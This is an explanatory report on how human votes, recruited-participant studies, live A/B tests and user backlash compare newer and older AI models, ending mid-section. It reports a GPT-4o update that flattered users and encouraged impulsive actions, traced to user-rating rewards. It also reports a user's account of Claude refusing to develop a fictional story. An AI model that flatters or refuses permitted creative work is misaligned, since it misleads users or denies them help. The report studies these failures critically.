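One of Meta's test models caused a dispute before the paper came out. In April 2025, Meta promoted the Arena result of Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on Arena was an experimental one customized to appeal to voters, not the one people could download. Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

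Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that Meta had not tuned the released model for Arena at all. In the same interview, which Willison also quotes, he said that Meta would "index primarily on the products".

The released version of Maverick ranks 260th on the November 2026 board. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released the year before Maverick, ranks 252nd and 255th, with two entries because Arena ran it at two levels of numerical precision. On software requests, Maverick ranks between those two entries. The released Maverick was therefore about as popular as the older model, although an Arena score for a different model had briefly suggested otherwise.

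Aliases create a milder form of the same problem. Willison warned in March 2025 that chatgpt-4o-latest was risky to build on because OpenAI tended to change it without notice. Arena now lists the March 2025 version of that model with its date, so readers can tell which version voters saw.

### Votes on models that did not change

A developer might also track people's ratings of a model over time and treat a drop as a sign that the model has become worse. Chen and colleagues used Arena to test whether ratings can drop when the model stays the same.

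They took Arena's public vote log from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only votes between two unchanging models. These were 33 dated snapshots and 73 models with published weights. They left out 23 names that could have pointed to more than one model. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. For each pair, they measured how the share of "both are bad" votes changed:

share of "both are bad" = usual share for that pair + β × months since May 2023.

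Because each pair has its own usual share, β measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed. The estimate was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), a fast rise relative to the average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters rejected both answers more often over time, but those who picked one remained as likely to pick the stronger model's. From January to August 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that favored one answer, with a trend of 0.00 points a month (±0.25). The share of ties did not change either.

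Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A voter has a minimum standard r, and perceives the two answers as having quality qₐ and q_b. The voter rejects both if

max(qₐ, q_b) < r,

and otherwise chooses the better one. If r rises, more pairs fail, but the better answer is still the better answer. Suppose the landlord rates the two notices 6 and 7 out of 10. With a standard of 5, the second notice wins. A year later, with a standard of 8, the landlord rejects both, even though the second is still the better of the two.

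Models on Arena improved quickly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters across the site called both answers bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Their standards apparently rose about as fast as the models improved.

A change in voters' standards can still affect Arena-style scores. Chen and colleagues' ratings count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose that 19% of votes are ordinary ties and the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15% to 25% of the total, the stronger model's overall win rate, including half wins, falls from 61.0% to 59.3%, and its lead falls from about 78 rating points to about 66. The gap between the versions looks smaller, though their order is unchanged.

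### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Harder prompts could produce the same pattern, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for each prompt's language, its length, whether it involved code or math, and seven labels for difficulty. The rise was still 1.57 points a month. It was 1.30 among easy English requests with a single exchange, and it also appeared in each of the seven most common languages. Only the estimate for frequently repeated prompts, 1.61, could have been due to chance, because there were too few votes to be sure.

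The log doesn't include the text of the prompts, so these labels could have missed some change in difficulty. Chen and colleagues calculated that, under the usual assumptions for this kind of check, the unmeasured differences would have to matter about 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole rise. Under looser assumptions, the figure drops to about 3.

They then checked whether the "unchanged" models had really stayed the same by looking at answer length, which changes to a snapshot's hidden instructions or settings would often affect. Only 8 of the 40 models checked had a stable answer length. Among pairs of those models, the rise was smaller but still clear, at 1.16 points a month. It was 1.41 for dated snapshots from OpenAI and Anthropic and 2.12 for models with published weights. This check would miss a change that made answers worse without changing their length, but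 such a change would have had to affect many models from different companies to explain the rise.

Arena's public code also records 56 changes to the voting page, 11 of them large. Chen and colleagues measured the trend only within the periods between changes, to exclude any sudden jump caused by a new layout. The rise was 2.61 points a month between large changes and 1.03 between changes of any size. They also looked for jumps at the large changes and found none bigger than those on 36 ordinary dates. The direction of the rise is clear, but its exact speed is uncertain because the estimates vary widely.

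Both returning and first-time voters on Arena became more likely to vote "both are bad" over time, which a change in who was voting could hardly explain. The log has a code for each voter, based on their internet address, though people in an office or a family can share one. Among the 24,508 codes that were active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. When the same code judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points. First-time voters' chance of rejecting both answers from a given pair rose by 1.25 points a month.

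Seeing one very good answer did not make people stricter on their next vote. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that standards rise slowly, with experience of AI in general. They couldn't test that directly because the log doesn't record which other chatbots people used. Average model quality on Arena also rose so closely with time that its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

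### Correcting for rising standards

If all voters become stricter at once, votes on unchanged models can show by how much. Suppose a chatbot's share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% to 22% in four months, while the share for pairs of unchanged models rises by 6 points. Stricter voting would then explain 6 of the chatbot's 7 points, and only the remaining point would need an explanation specific to the chatbot.

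Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average decline was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still appeared to be getting significantly worse.

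A developer could do the same by keeping an old snapshot in its tests. Without one, the developer may underrate a new version, because today's judges expect more than those who judged the old version a year earlier. A side-by-side vote largely avoids this problem, since the same person judges both answers at the same time.

The correction is not perfect, because the unchanged models still receive new prompts each month. Chen and colleagues suggest having people rate the same saved prompts and answers again as a stricter check. That could also help show whether voters now demand more or are just better at spotting mistakes, which can't be determined from the votes alone. Arena's voters chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so other people's standards may have risen more slowly. Most pairs were on the site together only briefly. For the few that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10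 points a month. The log ends in August 2024, before any GPT-5 model or Claude 4 existed, so it does not show whether voters have kept getting stricter since.

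## Studies with recruited participants

Anyone can choose to vote on Arena, whereas researchers who recruit participants can decide who takes part and compare different groups' choices. In three studies from 2026, an older OpenAI model did better than a newer one. HUMAINE, the largest of the three, was the only one in which that result came mainly from people choosing which model they liked better.

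### How HUMAINE works

The recruitment company Prolific runs HUMAINE and supplies its participants. For the version described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, it paid them £9 an hour. The 22 participant groups were three age bands and four ethnic groups in each of the United States and the United Kingdom, plus three US and five UK political groups. One person could belong to several groups.

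Conversations lasted at least three turns and typically six. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or kept pasting the same message, and Prolific removed anyone who received three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

The researchers had every message go to both models because separate conversations would soon diverge and could not be compared fairly. This complicates testing instruction following when a message responds to only one model's answer. Suppose one model gives the landlord a 64-word notice and the other keeps to the 50-word limit. If the landlord replies, "Shorten it to under 50 words," the first model can fix its mistake, but the second has to respond to a complaint about an answer it never gave.

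Participants then chose a winner or a tie on four dimensions, which the researchers had derived from a pilot study:

- **Task performance and reasoning:** how well the model did the task and reasoned about it
- **Communication style:** its language, tone and personality, and whether it gave the right amount of detail
- **Interaction fluidity:** how smoothly it handled follow-up questions and changes of direction
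- **Trust, ethics and safety:** how reliable, transparent and ethical it seemed.

Finally, participants chose an overall winner. None of the five questions is about whether the model did what the person requested. Task performance comes closest, but a model that ignores "don't apologise" might lose votes on communication style instead.

The answers also overlap heavily. In Prolific's June 2026 analysis, *The State of HUMAINE*, a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variation across the five ratings. Prolific attributes this to a halo effect, in which people who like a model tend to rate it well on everything. But in about 17% of the votes with an overall winner, that winner lost on at least one of the four dimensions. For example, a landlord could decide that one model did the task better but choose the other overall because its notice was friendlier.

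### Census weighting and disagreement by age

Groups of equal size are useful for comparing people of different ages, but they do not match the population. The scoring method, set out in Prolific's *HUMAINE*, corrects for this. For each question, a model has a baseline skill θ and a total adjustment u for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The advantage of model A over model B is

η = (θ(A) − θ(B)) + (u(A) − u(B)) / √3,

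and A's odds of beating B are e^(2η) to 1. Davidson's formula accounts for ties. Prolific then averages the adjustments according to each group's share of the population in census data.

The weighting can change which model is ahead. Suppose A's advantage is 0.2 among younger people and −0.1 among older people, and evenly matched models tie 10% of the time. With equal numbers of each group, the average advantage is 0.05, and A scores about 52% if ties count as half a win. If only 30% of the population is young, the average is −0.01, and A scores just under 50%. Weighting can't correct for differences that the census categories don't capture, such as any between people who sign up for paid online studies and those who don't.

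Participants' preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. The 28 models' ranks within an age group differed from their overall ranks by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, the favorite of younger Americans, came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants. The groups had broadly similar numbers of comparisons, so sampling error can't easily explain the larger differences by age.

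Age still poorly predicts any one person's judgment. Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. But a small average difference between groups can move a model several places in the ranking, because the models in the middle are nearly tied.

### The GPT-5.6 models

OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026: Sol for difficult reasoning and long tasks, Terra for everyday business use, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Within a day, more than 2,000 people had tested them on HUMAINE in nearly 2,900 comparisons. Bhatia (2026) reported where they ranked among 54 models in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*.

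| Model | Overall rank | Task performance | Communication style | Interaction fluidity | Trust and ethics | Fitted win rate against GPT-5.2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 27 | 14 | 29 | 23 | 19 | 43% |
| Luna | 36 | 33 | 35 | 33 | 33 | 36% |
| Sol | 38 | 35 | 38 | 39 | 34 | 33% |

All three ranked below GPT-5.2 Chat (11th), GPT-5.4 (16th) and GPT-5.5 (19th). Among these six models, the older ones consistently ranked higher, but GPT-5, which is even older, ranked below all of them at 42nd.

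The win rates against GPT-5.2 Chat correspond to deficits of about 49, 100 and 123 Elo points, much larger than most of the gaps between OpenAI models on Arena. But these win rates are predicted from the fitted scores, not counted from direct votes. Terra had roughly 1,100 comparisons, of which 199 were against Sol. If the rest were spread evenly, fewer than 20 were against GPT-5.2 Chat. Terra's 43% win rate therefore depends mostly on how the two models did against others, and on the assumption that people's preferences follow a consistent order.

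With so few votes, the exact ranks are also uncertain. Bhatia suggests reading Terra's rank as in the twenties, and Luna's and Sol's as between the mid-thirties and about 40. That puts Luna and Sol clearly behind GPT-5.5, but Terra may be close to it. Early results from three American groups, led by people aged 18 to 34, put Terra ahead. Prolific updates the ranking as it collects more votes. The July results predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

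Bhatia calls the result unusual because earlier groups of new models from major developers had entered level with or above that developer's existing models. OpenAI's record in the July ranking does not fit this pattern well. GPT-5 ranked well below Terra, which was roughly level with GPT-4.1, a model older than GPT-5. Ranks may have changed since the models first appeared, but GPT-5.6 does not appear to be the only OpenAI release to rank below an older model.

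### Why GPT-5.6 may have ranked lower

The topics probably put Sol at a disadvantage. Participants asked for information in about half of HUMAINE conversations, for personal advice in many others, and for technical help in fewer than 3%. Few would have needed the difficult reasoning that OpenAI built Sol for. Roughly four in ten votes on task performance were ties, so style could more easily determine the winner.

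Bhatia argues that an OpenAI model's rank depends largely on how it was tuned for conversation. Models built mainly for reasoning, such as o3 and GPT-5, were in the bottom third, while GPT-5.2 Chat was 11th. Arena voters also ranked the chat version of GPT-5.2 well above the reasoning version. However, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which Prolific had described as among the models that most clearly won on substance, were both in the top 20, so a model can apparently rank well without winning on charm.

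The direct comparisons between Terra and Sol also suggest that Sol's problems went beyond style. Among participants who preferred one model, 74% chose Terra for task performance, the dimension closest to instruction following, compared with 71% for interaction fluidity and 61% for communication style. One participant wrote that Sol "gave ok answers, but were quite brief", and this brevity may have counted against it on the task as well as on style.

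Bhatia gives only overall ranks for GPT-5.2 Chat, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it is harder to compare the new models with them on task performance. Terra ranked 14th on task performance, so it may have handled people's tasks as well as GPT-5.5 did and lost on communication style. Luna and Sol ranked in the thirties on task performance, so that explanation is less likely for them.

Prolific has a commercial interest in these results. It charges researchers a fee for each participant's submission (Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*) and offers HUMAINE to AI labs (Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals*). A new model that does well on benchmarks but poorly with people helps advertise human testing. Prolific releases the votes from the original study but not the conversations, so outsiders can't check whether a losing model ignored an instruction or just gave less appealing answers.

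### GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 for different users

A preference for an older model can also depend on how much the prompt reveals about the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge the answers informally. They first surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

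They then tried to imitate the practice automatically. They took 100 short Python problems from each of two benchmarks and invented four users, from a beginner who wanted clear explanations to an advanced developer who wanted concise code. GPT-5.1 rewrote the problems as each user might have asked them, without changing the underlying tasks. They also used a separate set of neutral paraphrases to check whether any change of wording would have the same effect.

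GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o answered every version. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, that answer won. Otherwise, AI judges compared the answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, such as clarity and how well the code would fit into the user's work. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won on one of the two benchmarks.

| User | Original prompts | Neutral paraphrases | Prompts rewritten for the user |
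|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

On the original prompts, the judges strongly favored GPT-4o for the two less experienced users. Rewriting the prompts reversed this preference, while neutral paraphrases barely changed it. Results were similar on the second benchmark, where GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 13% to 90%.

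Correctness had little to do with GPT-4o's advantage, because both models solved about 93% of the original problems. Itzhak and colleagues read GPT-5.1's answers to benchmark prompts and found that it often gave a concise solution with little explanation. The original prompts asked only for a function, so the models didn't know, as the judges did, that the user was a beginner. GPT-4o may have won because it gave explanations that the prompts didn't request but a beginner would have liked.

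GPT-5.1 won with the rewritten prompts, which stated more of what the user wanted. This would be expected if the newer model followed stated instructions better and the older one's default style happened to suit beginners. The landlord's case is similar, since including an apology is hardly a failure to follow instructions if the landlord never said to leave it out. But the rewriting also changed the prompts' length, context and level of detail, so the experiment does not isolate instruction following.

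### Which judgments came from people

AI models made all the judgments in the table. One of them, GPT-5.1, judged its own answers to prompts it had rewritten. Removing its votes made little difference to the beginner's results. GPT-5.1 then won 14% of comparisons on the original prompts and 93% on the rewritten ones. The two remaining judges could still share a bias, such as favoring answers that mention the user's stated preferences.

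Six graduate students checked only a small sample of 32 pairs of answers. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and they judged the pairs on behalf of either a beginner or an advanced developer. Twenty-four pairs answered original prompts and eight answered rewritten ones. Some pairs compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with its much smaller Gemma 3, and the rest compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o. If the sample was evenly balanced, only about six pairs compared the OpenAI models on original prompts from a beginner's perspective.

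| Prompts | Students agreed with each other | Students agreed with AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 90% |
| Rewritten | 40% | 50% |

The students' choices therefore give some support to the AI judges on the original prompts, where GPT-4o was ahead for beginners. Even this agreement is probably higher than it would be on a typical pair, because Itzhak and colleagues excluded very long answers and cases where the AI judges disagreed too much.

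On the rewritten prompts, the students agreed no more often than by chance, so only AI judgments support the reversal in favor of GPT-5.1. The students found the task exhausting and sometimes skimmed long answers. Some struggled to judge technical requests they would not have made themselves. Itzhak and colleagues call the human results on these prompts inconclusive and acknowledge that the AI judges may be biased. A stronger test would have actual beginners write their own requests and choose between the answers.

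### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in scripted conversations

Professional script writers wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines in UPHELD, a conversation dataset from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The conversations cover subjects such as cooking a recipe, canceling a subscription or choosing a college major. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) stopped each conversation at various points and had language models write the next line.

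Five raters then compared each model's line with the one the script writer had written, without knowing where either came from. They scored the similarity in content from 1 to 5 and the similarity in style as 1, 3 or 5. They also judged whether the model's line was a reasonable continuation.

GPT-3.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-4o. Subasic and colleagues say people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's output, but the raters did not choose between the two models. The content and style scores measure how closely each model matched the script, and a reply that differs from the script can still be better for the user.

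The scoring instructions also put longer replies at a disadvantage. If a model's reply contained everything in the writer's line plus further relevant details, raters could give it at most 3 out of 5 for content. In one published example, a student asks how much money Janet has after starting with $5, spending $3 and getting $1.50 back. The script writer's assistant gives the correct answer, $3.50, and offers to explain it. The model reaches the same answer but shows each step. One rater gave the model's reply 2 out of 5 for content and the lowest score for style, but still judged it reasonable.

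Subasic and colleagues were surprised by GPT-3.5's lead, so they examined 60 randomly chosen turns on which the two models had received different scores. Evaluators judged whether each reply sounded human or like a template, and described how it differed from the script writer's line. They found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging than GPT-3.5. This plausibly explains its lower scores, especially given the limit on content scores for longer replies. But 60 turns is a small sample, and a reply can be too wordy for a casual conversation and still do everything the user asked.

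The reasonableness score in UPHELD comes closer to measuring instruction following, because the guidelines suggested that raters ask whether the user would be happy with the reply. All the language models scored above 80% of the maximum, with little difference between them, so this score gives no clear sign that GPT-3.5 served users better than GPT-4o. Raters could still reject a reply for being too long.

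Comparing replies with a script makes more sense when a request has one natural answer. To check whether the scripted requests did, Subasic and colleagues had GPT-4o write two replies at each of 100 points in the scripts and then judge whether their content was similar. It judged 93% of the pairs similar, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. This shows that GPT-4o tends to give similar replies to such requests, but not that a script writer would have given the same reply.

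GPT-5 scored higher than both older models, so the scores did not keep falling with each new version. Upwork also trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on the writers' style by fine-tuning it on other conversations from the same collection, and its content and style scores rose by about 40%, to roughly the level of GPT-5.

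## Tests on live users and reactions when a model is replaced

A developer can also test a new version on people who are already using its product and may not know that anything has changed.

### Two kinds of live test

In a side-by-side test, the product occasionally shows a user two answers to the same request and asks which is better. For example, a landlord who asked for a notice would see two versions and pick one. The result is a preference rate, as in a laboratory test, but the person judging the answers also wrote the prompt.

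In an A/B test, the developer randomly splits users into two groups and gives each group a different version of the model. Each user sees only one version's response, and might click thumbs up, click thumbs down or leave without rating it. The developer then compares the groups' ratings or their later use of the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests before each ChatGPT update, which track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

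An A/B result can't be converted into a preference rate. Suppose 80% of the old version's ratings are thumbs up, compared with 82% of the new version's. Raters might still choose the new version in 70% of side-by-side comparisons, because a thumbs-up only means that an answer was good enough.

A/B tests also need far more data. The standard error of the difference between two groups is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

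To distinguish 82% from 80%, the developer needs about 3,000 ratings in each group. If users rate one answer in 200, that means 600,000 answers per group. The developer could distinguish a 70% preference rate from an even split after about 20 side-by-side comparisons.

The advantage of an A/B test is that each person uses one version throughout. If a landlord asks for a notice and replies, "Too long," the complaint goes only to the version that wrote it. People can also adapt their requests to the new version, and the developer can see whether they come back. Because both groups use the product at the same time, rising standards among users can't explain a difference between them.

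### Grok 4.1

xAI tested Grok 4.1 on live traffic for two weeks before announcing it. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company sent preliminary builds to a growing share of users on its website, its mobile apps and the social network X from November 1 to 14, 2025. In blind comparisons during that period, Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of the time against the previous production model, equivalent to a lead of about 106 Elo points. Users who hadn't heard about a new model couldn't favor it for being new.

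The announcement leaves out most of what a reader would need to interpret the figure:

- **Sample size:** About 8,800 independent comparisons would give a margin of error of one percentage point. The second decimal place would be meaningful only with about 350 million.
- **Ties:** If 30% of verdicts were ties and xAI counted each as half a win, Grok 4.1 won about 71% of the rest.
- **Judges:** The phrase "on live traffic" suggests that users made the choices, but xAI did not say so. It did use AI models to evaluate answers when it trained Grok 4.1.
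- **Versions:** xAI did not name the previous production model. It also tested more than one build of Grok 4.1, so the figure may be an average over several slightly different models.

The missing sample size is probably the least serious of these omissions, since a service as large as Grok can collect thousands of comparisons quickly. xAI also reported that the new model's two modes ranked first and second in Arena's voting, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

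Neither result measures instruction following alone. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to improve its style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. One of its examples, like OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, is a sad message that contains no instruction: "I miss my cat so much it hurts." The older model offers five sympathetic sentences and asks for a favorite memory. Grok 4.1 writes about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep and ends with a heart.

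### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Good results from live users can also mislead a developer. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. A longer account, published on May 2, describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which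 had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. The landlord asks whether a rather rude notice is ready to send. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on expected user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

- frank answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w
- flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

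Training favors the frank answer while w is below one third, and the flattering answer once w is above it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, although OpenAI published no figures. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

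The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. User ratings were part of both the training and the test, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well. A brief test may also end before people tire of flattery. The landlord might enjoy the first compliment about a notice but stop believing such compliments by the tenth. In its first account, OpenAI acknowledges that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

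OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after the full release, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce its flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good.

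The case matters for instruction following because someone who asks for an opinion usually wants an honest one. A flattering answer doesn't meet that request, but users may still give it a thumbs-up.

### The replacement and retirement of GPT-4o

Just over three months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts. On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 became the default model in ChatGPT, and most users lost access to GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. People protested on X under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. The company later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to a new model and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It announced GPT-4o's retirement on January 29, 2026, and removed it from ChatGPT on February 13.

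After GPT-4o became available again, people who selected it did not always get it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject. Some complaints about GPT-4o from that autumn may therefore have been about a different model.

Unlike participants in a blind comparison, the protesters knew which model they were using, and many had just lost one they relied on. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person who had given the chatbot a name wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and lost access to it without notice.

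Some complaints were about answer quality. Users in Lai's study called GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex professional work. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), which covers Japanese and English speakers, includes one person's comment that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Another person found it better than the old one at some tasks.

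People also objected to losing the choice. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Lai treats this difference as only suggestive because the first group had just 31 posts. A person can resent a forced change even if the new model follows their instructions better.

Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could count toward two categories.

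| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared history of work | 11% |

None of the categories is specifically about following instructions. The second comes closest, but it combines response quality with traits such as naturalness and empathy.

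The posts show why some people wanted GPT-4o back, but not how many did. They came from 6,270 accounts, which posted an average of about ten times each. OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025, or about 80,000 for every account in the study. Many people who missed GPT-4o would never have posted about it, but people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

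Users may also be wrong about what has changed. Many called GPT-4o's successors "cold" or "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, found no earlier published study that had tested such claims. It concluded that something other than empathy had changed.

### Reactions to other releases

Some Reddit users welcomed new models and others disliked them. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025. A language model classified posts as positive, neutral or negative about the AI model they mentioned. The table shows how the shares changed, in percentage points, after four releases.

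| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | Subjects that people discussed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | The loss of GPT-4o, apparent declines in performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, unreliability, Grok's personality |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors and downtime, censorship, comparisons with rivals |

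GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. Reception partly recovered with GPT-5.1 three months later, mainly because fewer people complained about lost features and unreliability, rather than because many were enthusiastic.

Much of this had little to do with answer quality. DeepSeek R1 attracted so many new users that people often couldn't get it to respond, though some of the same discussions praised its technical ability. Claude 4 came out alongside the general release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Rahimzadeh and colleagues read samples of posts from the themes that shrank and grew most, and found that mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 in 100 before the release to 64 in 100 after, so the favorable reaction was to both the model and the product.

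Some complaints concern whether a model does what the user asks. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) described asking Claude to develop a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that challenge religious beliefs. Claude refused, even after Grush explained that it was fiction, but complied when Grush repeated the same prompts in a new conversation. A single refusal can therefore be misleading, though Grush also reported more refusals from several of the newer Claude models than from Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In a poll of 168 readers, 36% said that Claude pushed back too hard and 39% said they had noticed no problem. The readers chose whether to vote and knew which model they were judging.

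### What blind votes showed about GPT-4o and GPT-5

Blind votes on Arena show a weaker preference for the older model than the protests suggested. The March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranks above GPT-5 Chat on the November 2026 board, but the estimated gap means people would choose its answer only about 52% of the time. Its lead over GPT-5 High is small enough to be a tie.

Voters who didn't know the models' names showed no clear preference for GPT-5, which makes it harder to dismiss the protests as nostalgia. They didn't strongly prefer GPT-4o either, though an average near 50% could still include a minority who did.

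Arena also can't reproduce what the protesters had lost, because the models it compares have no history with the voter. To test the protesters' claims, long-term users could compare both models blind on their usual requests, with the same saved memories available to each. If they still preferred GPT-4o, the cause would be its answers rather than its name or how OpenAI withdrew it.

Outside researchers may no longer be able to run that test. On February 17, 2026, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version used in ChatGPT, from its API. The newest dated snapshot of GPT-4o that Wu could find was from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes that people had become used to.

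### Subscriptions and switching

People's later decisions about whether to leave a service might seem like better evidence than their posts, because leaving takes effort. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used credit and debit card records to study payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.9% of US consumers paid for at least one of these companies' AI services, including 2.4% who paid OpenAI and 0.5% who paid Anthropic. Between 20% and 45% of each company's subscribers were still paying a year later.

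If subscribers leave at a constant rate, annual retention R implies that

share leaving each month = 1 − R^(1/12),

which is about 6% when R is 45% and 13% when R is 20%. Many people would therefore leave in any given month, with or without a new model. Egan and colleagues did find that switching rose around major releases.

That increase can't show whether a new version was better than the same developer's previous one, because card payments identify the company but not the model. Someone who kept paying for ChatGPT in August 2025 went from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without necessarily buying anything new. A customer who left for Claude was choosing between companies, whose products also differ in price, usage limits and connections to other software.

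Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that payment records can't show why people chose a service or how satisfied they were with its answers. The records also exclude free users and business accounts. The main analysis covers 82 million of the 174 million people in the original data, because it includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions.

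People who pay for several AI services may cancel one because they need it less often, so a cancellation isn't necessarily a rejection. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, quotes the attorney Jonathan Gropper, who compares people with several AI subscriptions to a mechanic with more than one type of screwdriver. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services was common but had become less common as each company's models became more capable.

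The same behavior can also look better or worse depending on which figure is used. CBS News reported a finding by the bank PNC that the average AI subscription lasts seven months. PNC's researchers took this as a sign that many users find lasting value. If subscribers canceled at a constant rate, that average would mean only about 16% remained after a year.

How long people stay depends on the competition as well as the model. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, an analysis by the venture capital firm a16z, followed people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 at different times. About 40% of those who started in May 2025, when it was released, were still using it by the fourth month. People who started that fall left faster. The firm suggests the model no longer stood out by then, which would mean retention fell without the model getting any worse.

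New releases may also attract new users rather than take users from existing services. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study summarized by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, examined app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth across all the assistants, with little sign that the assistants took users from one another. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the card data, because most people who download an assistant never pay for it.

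### How fast developers move to new models

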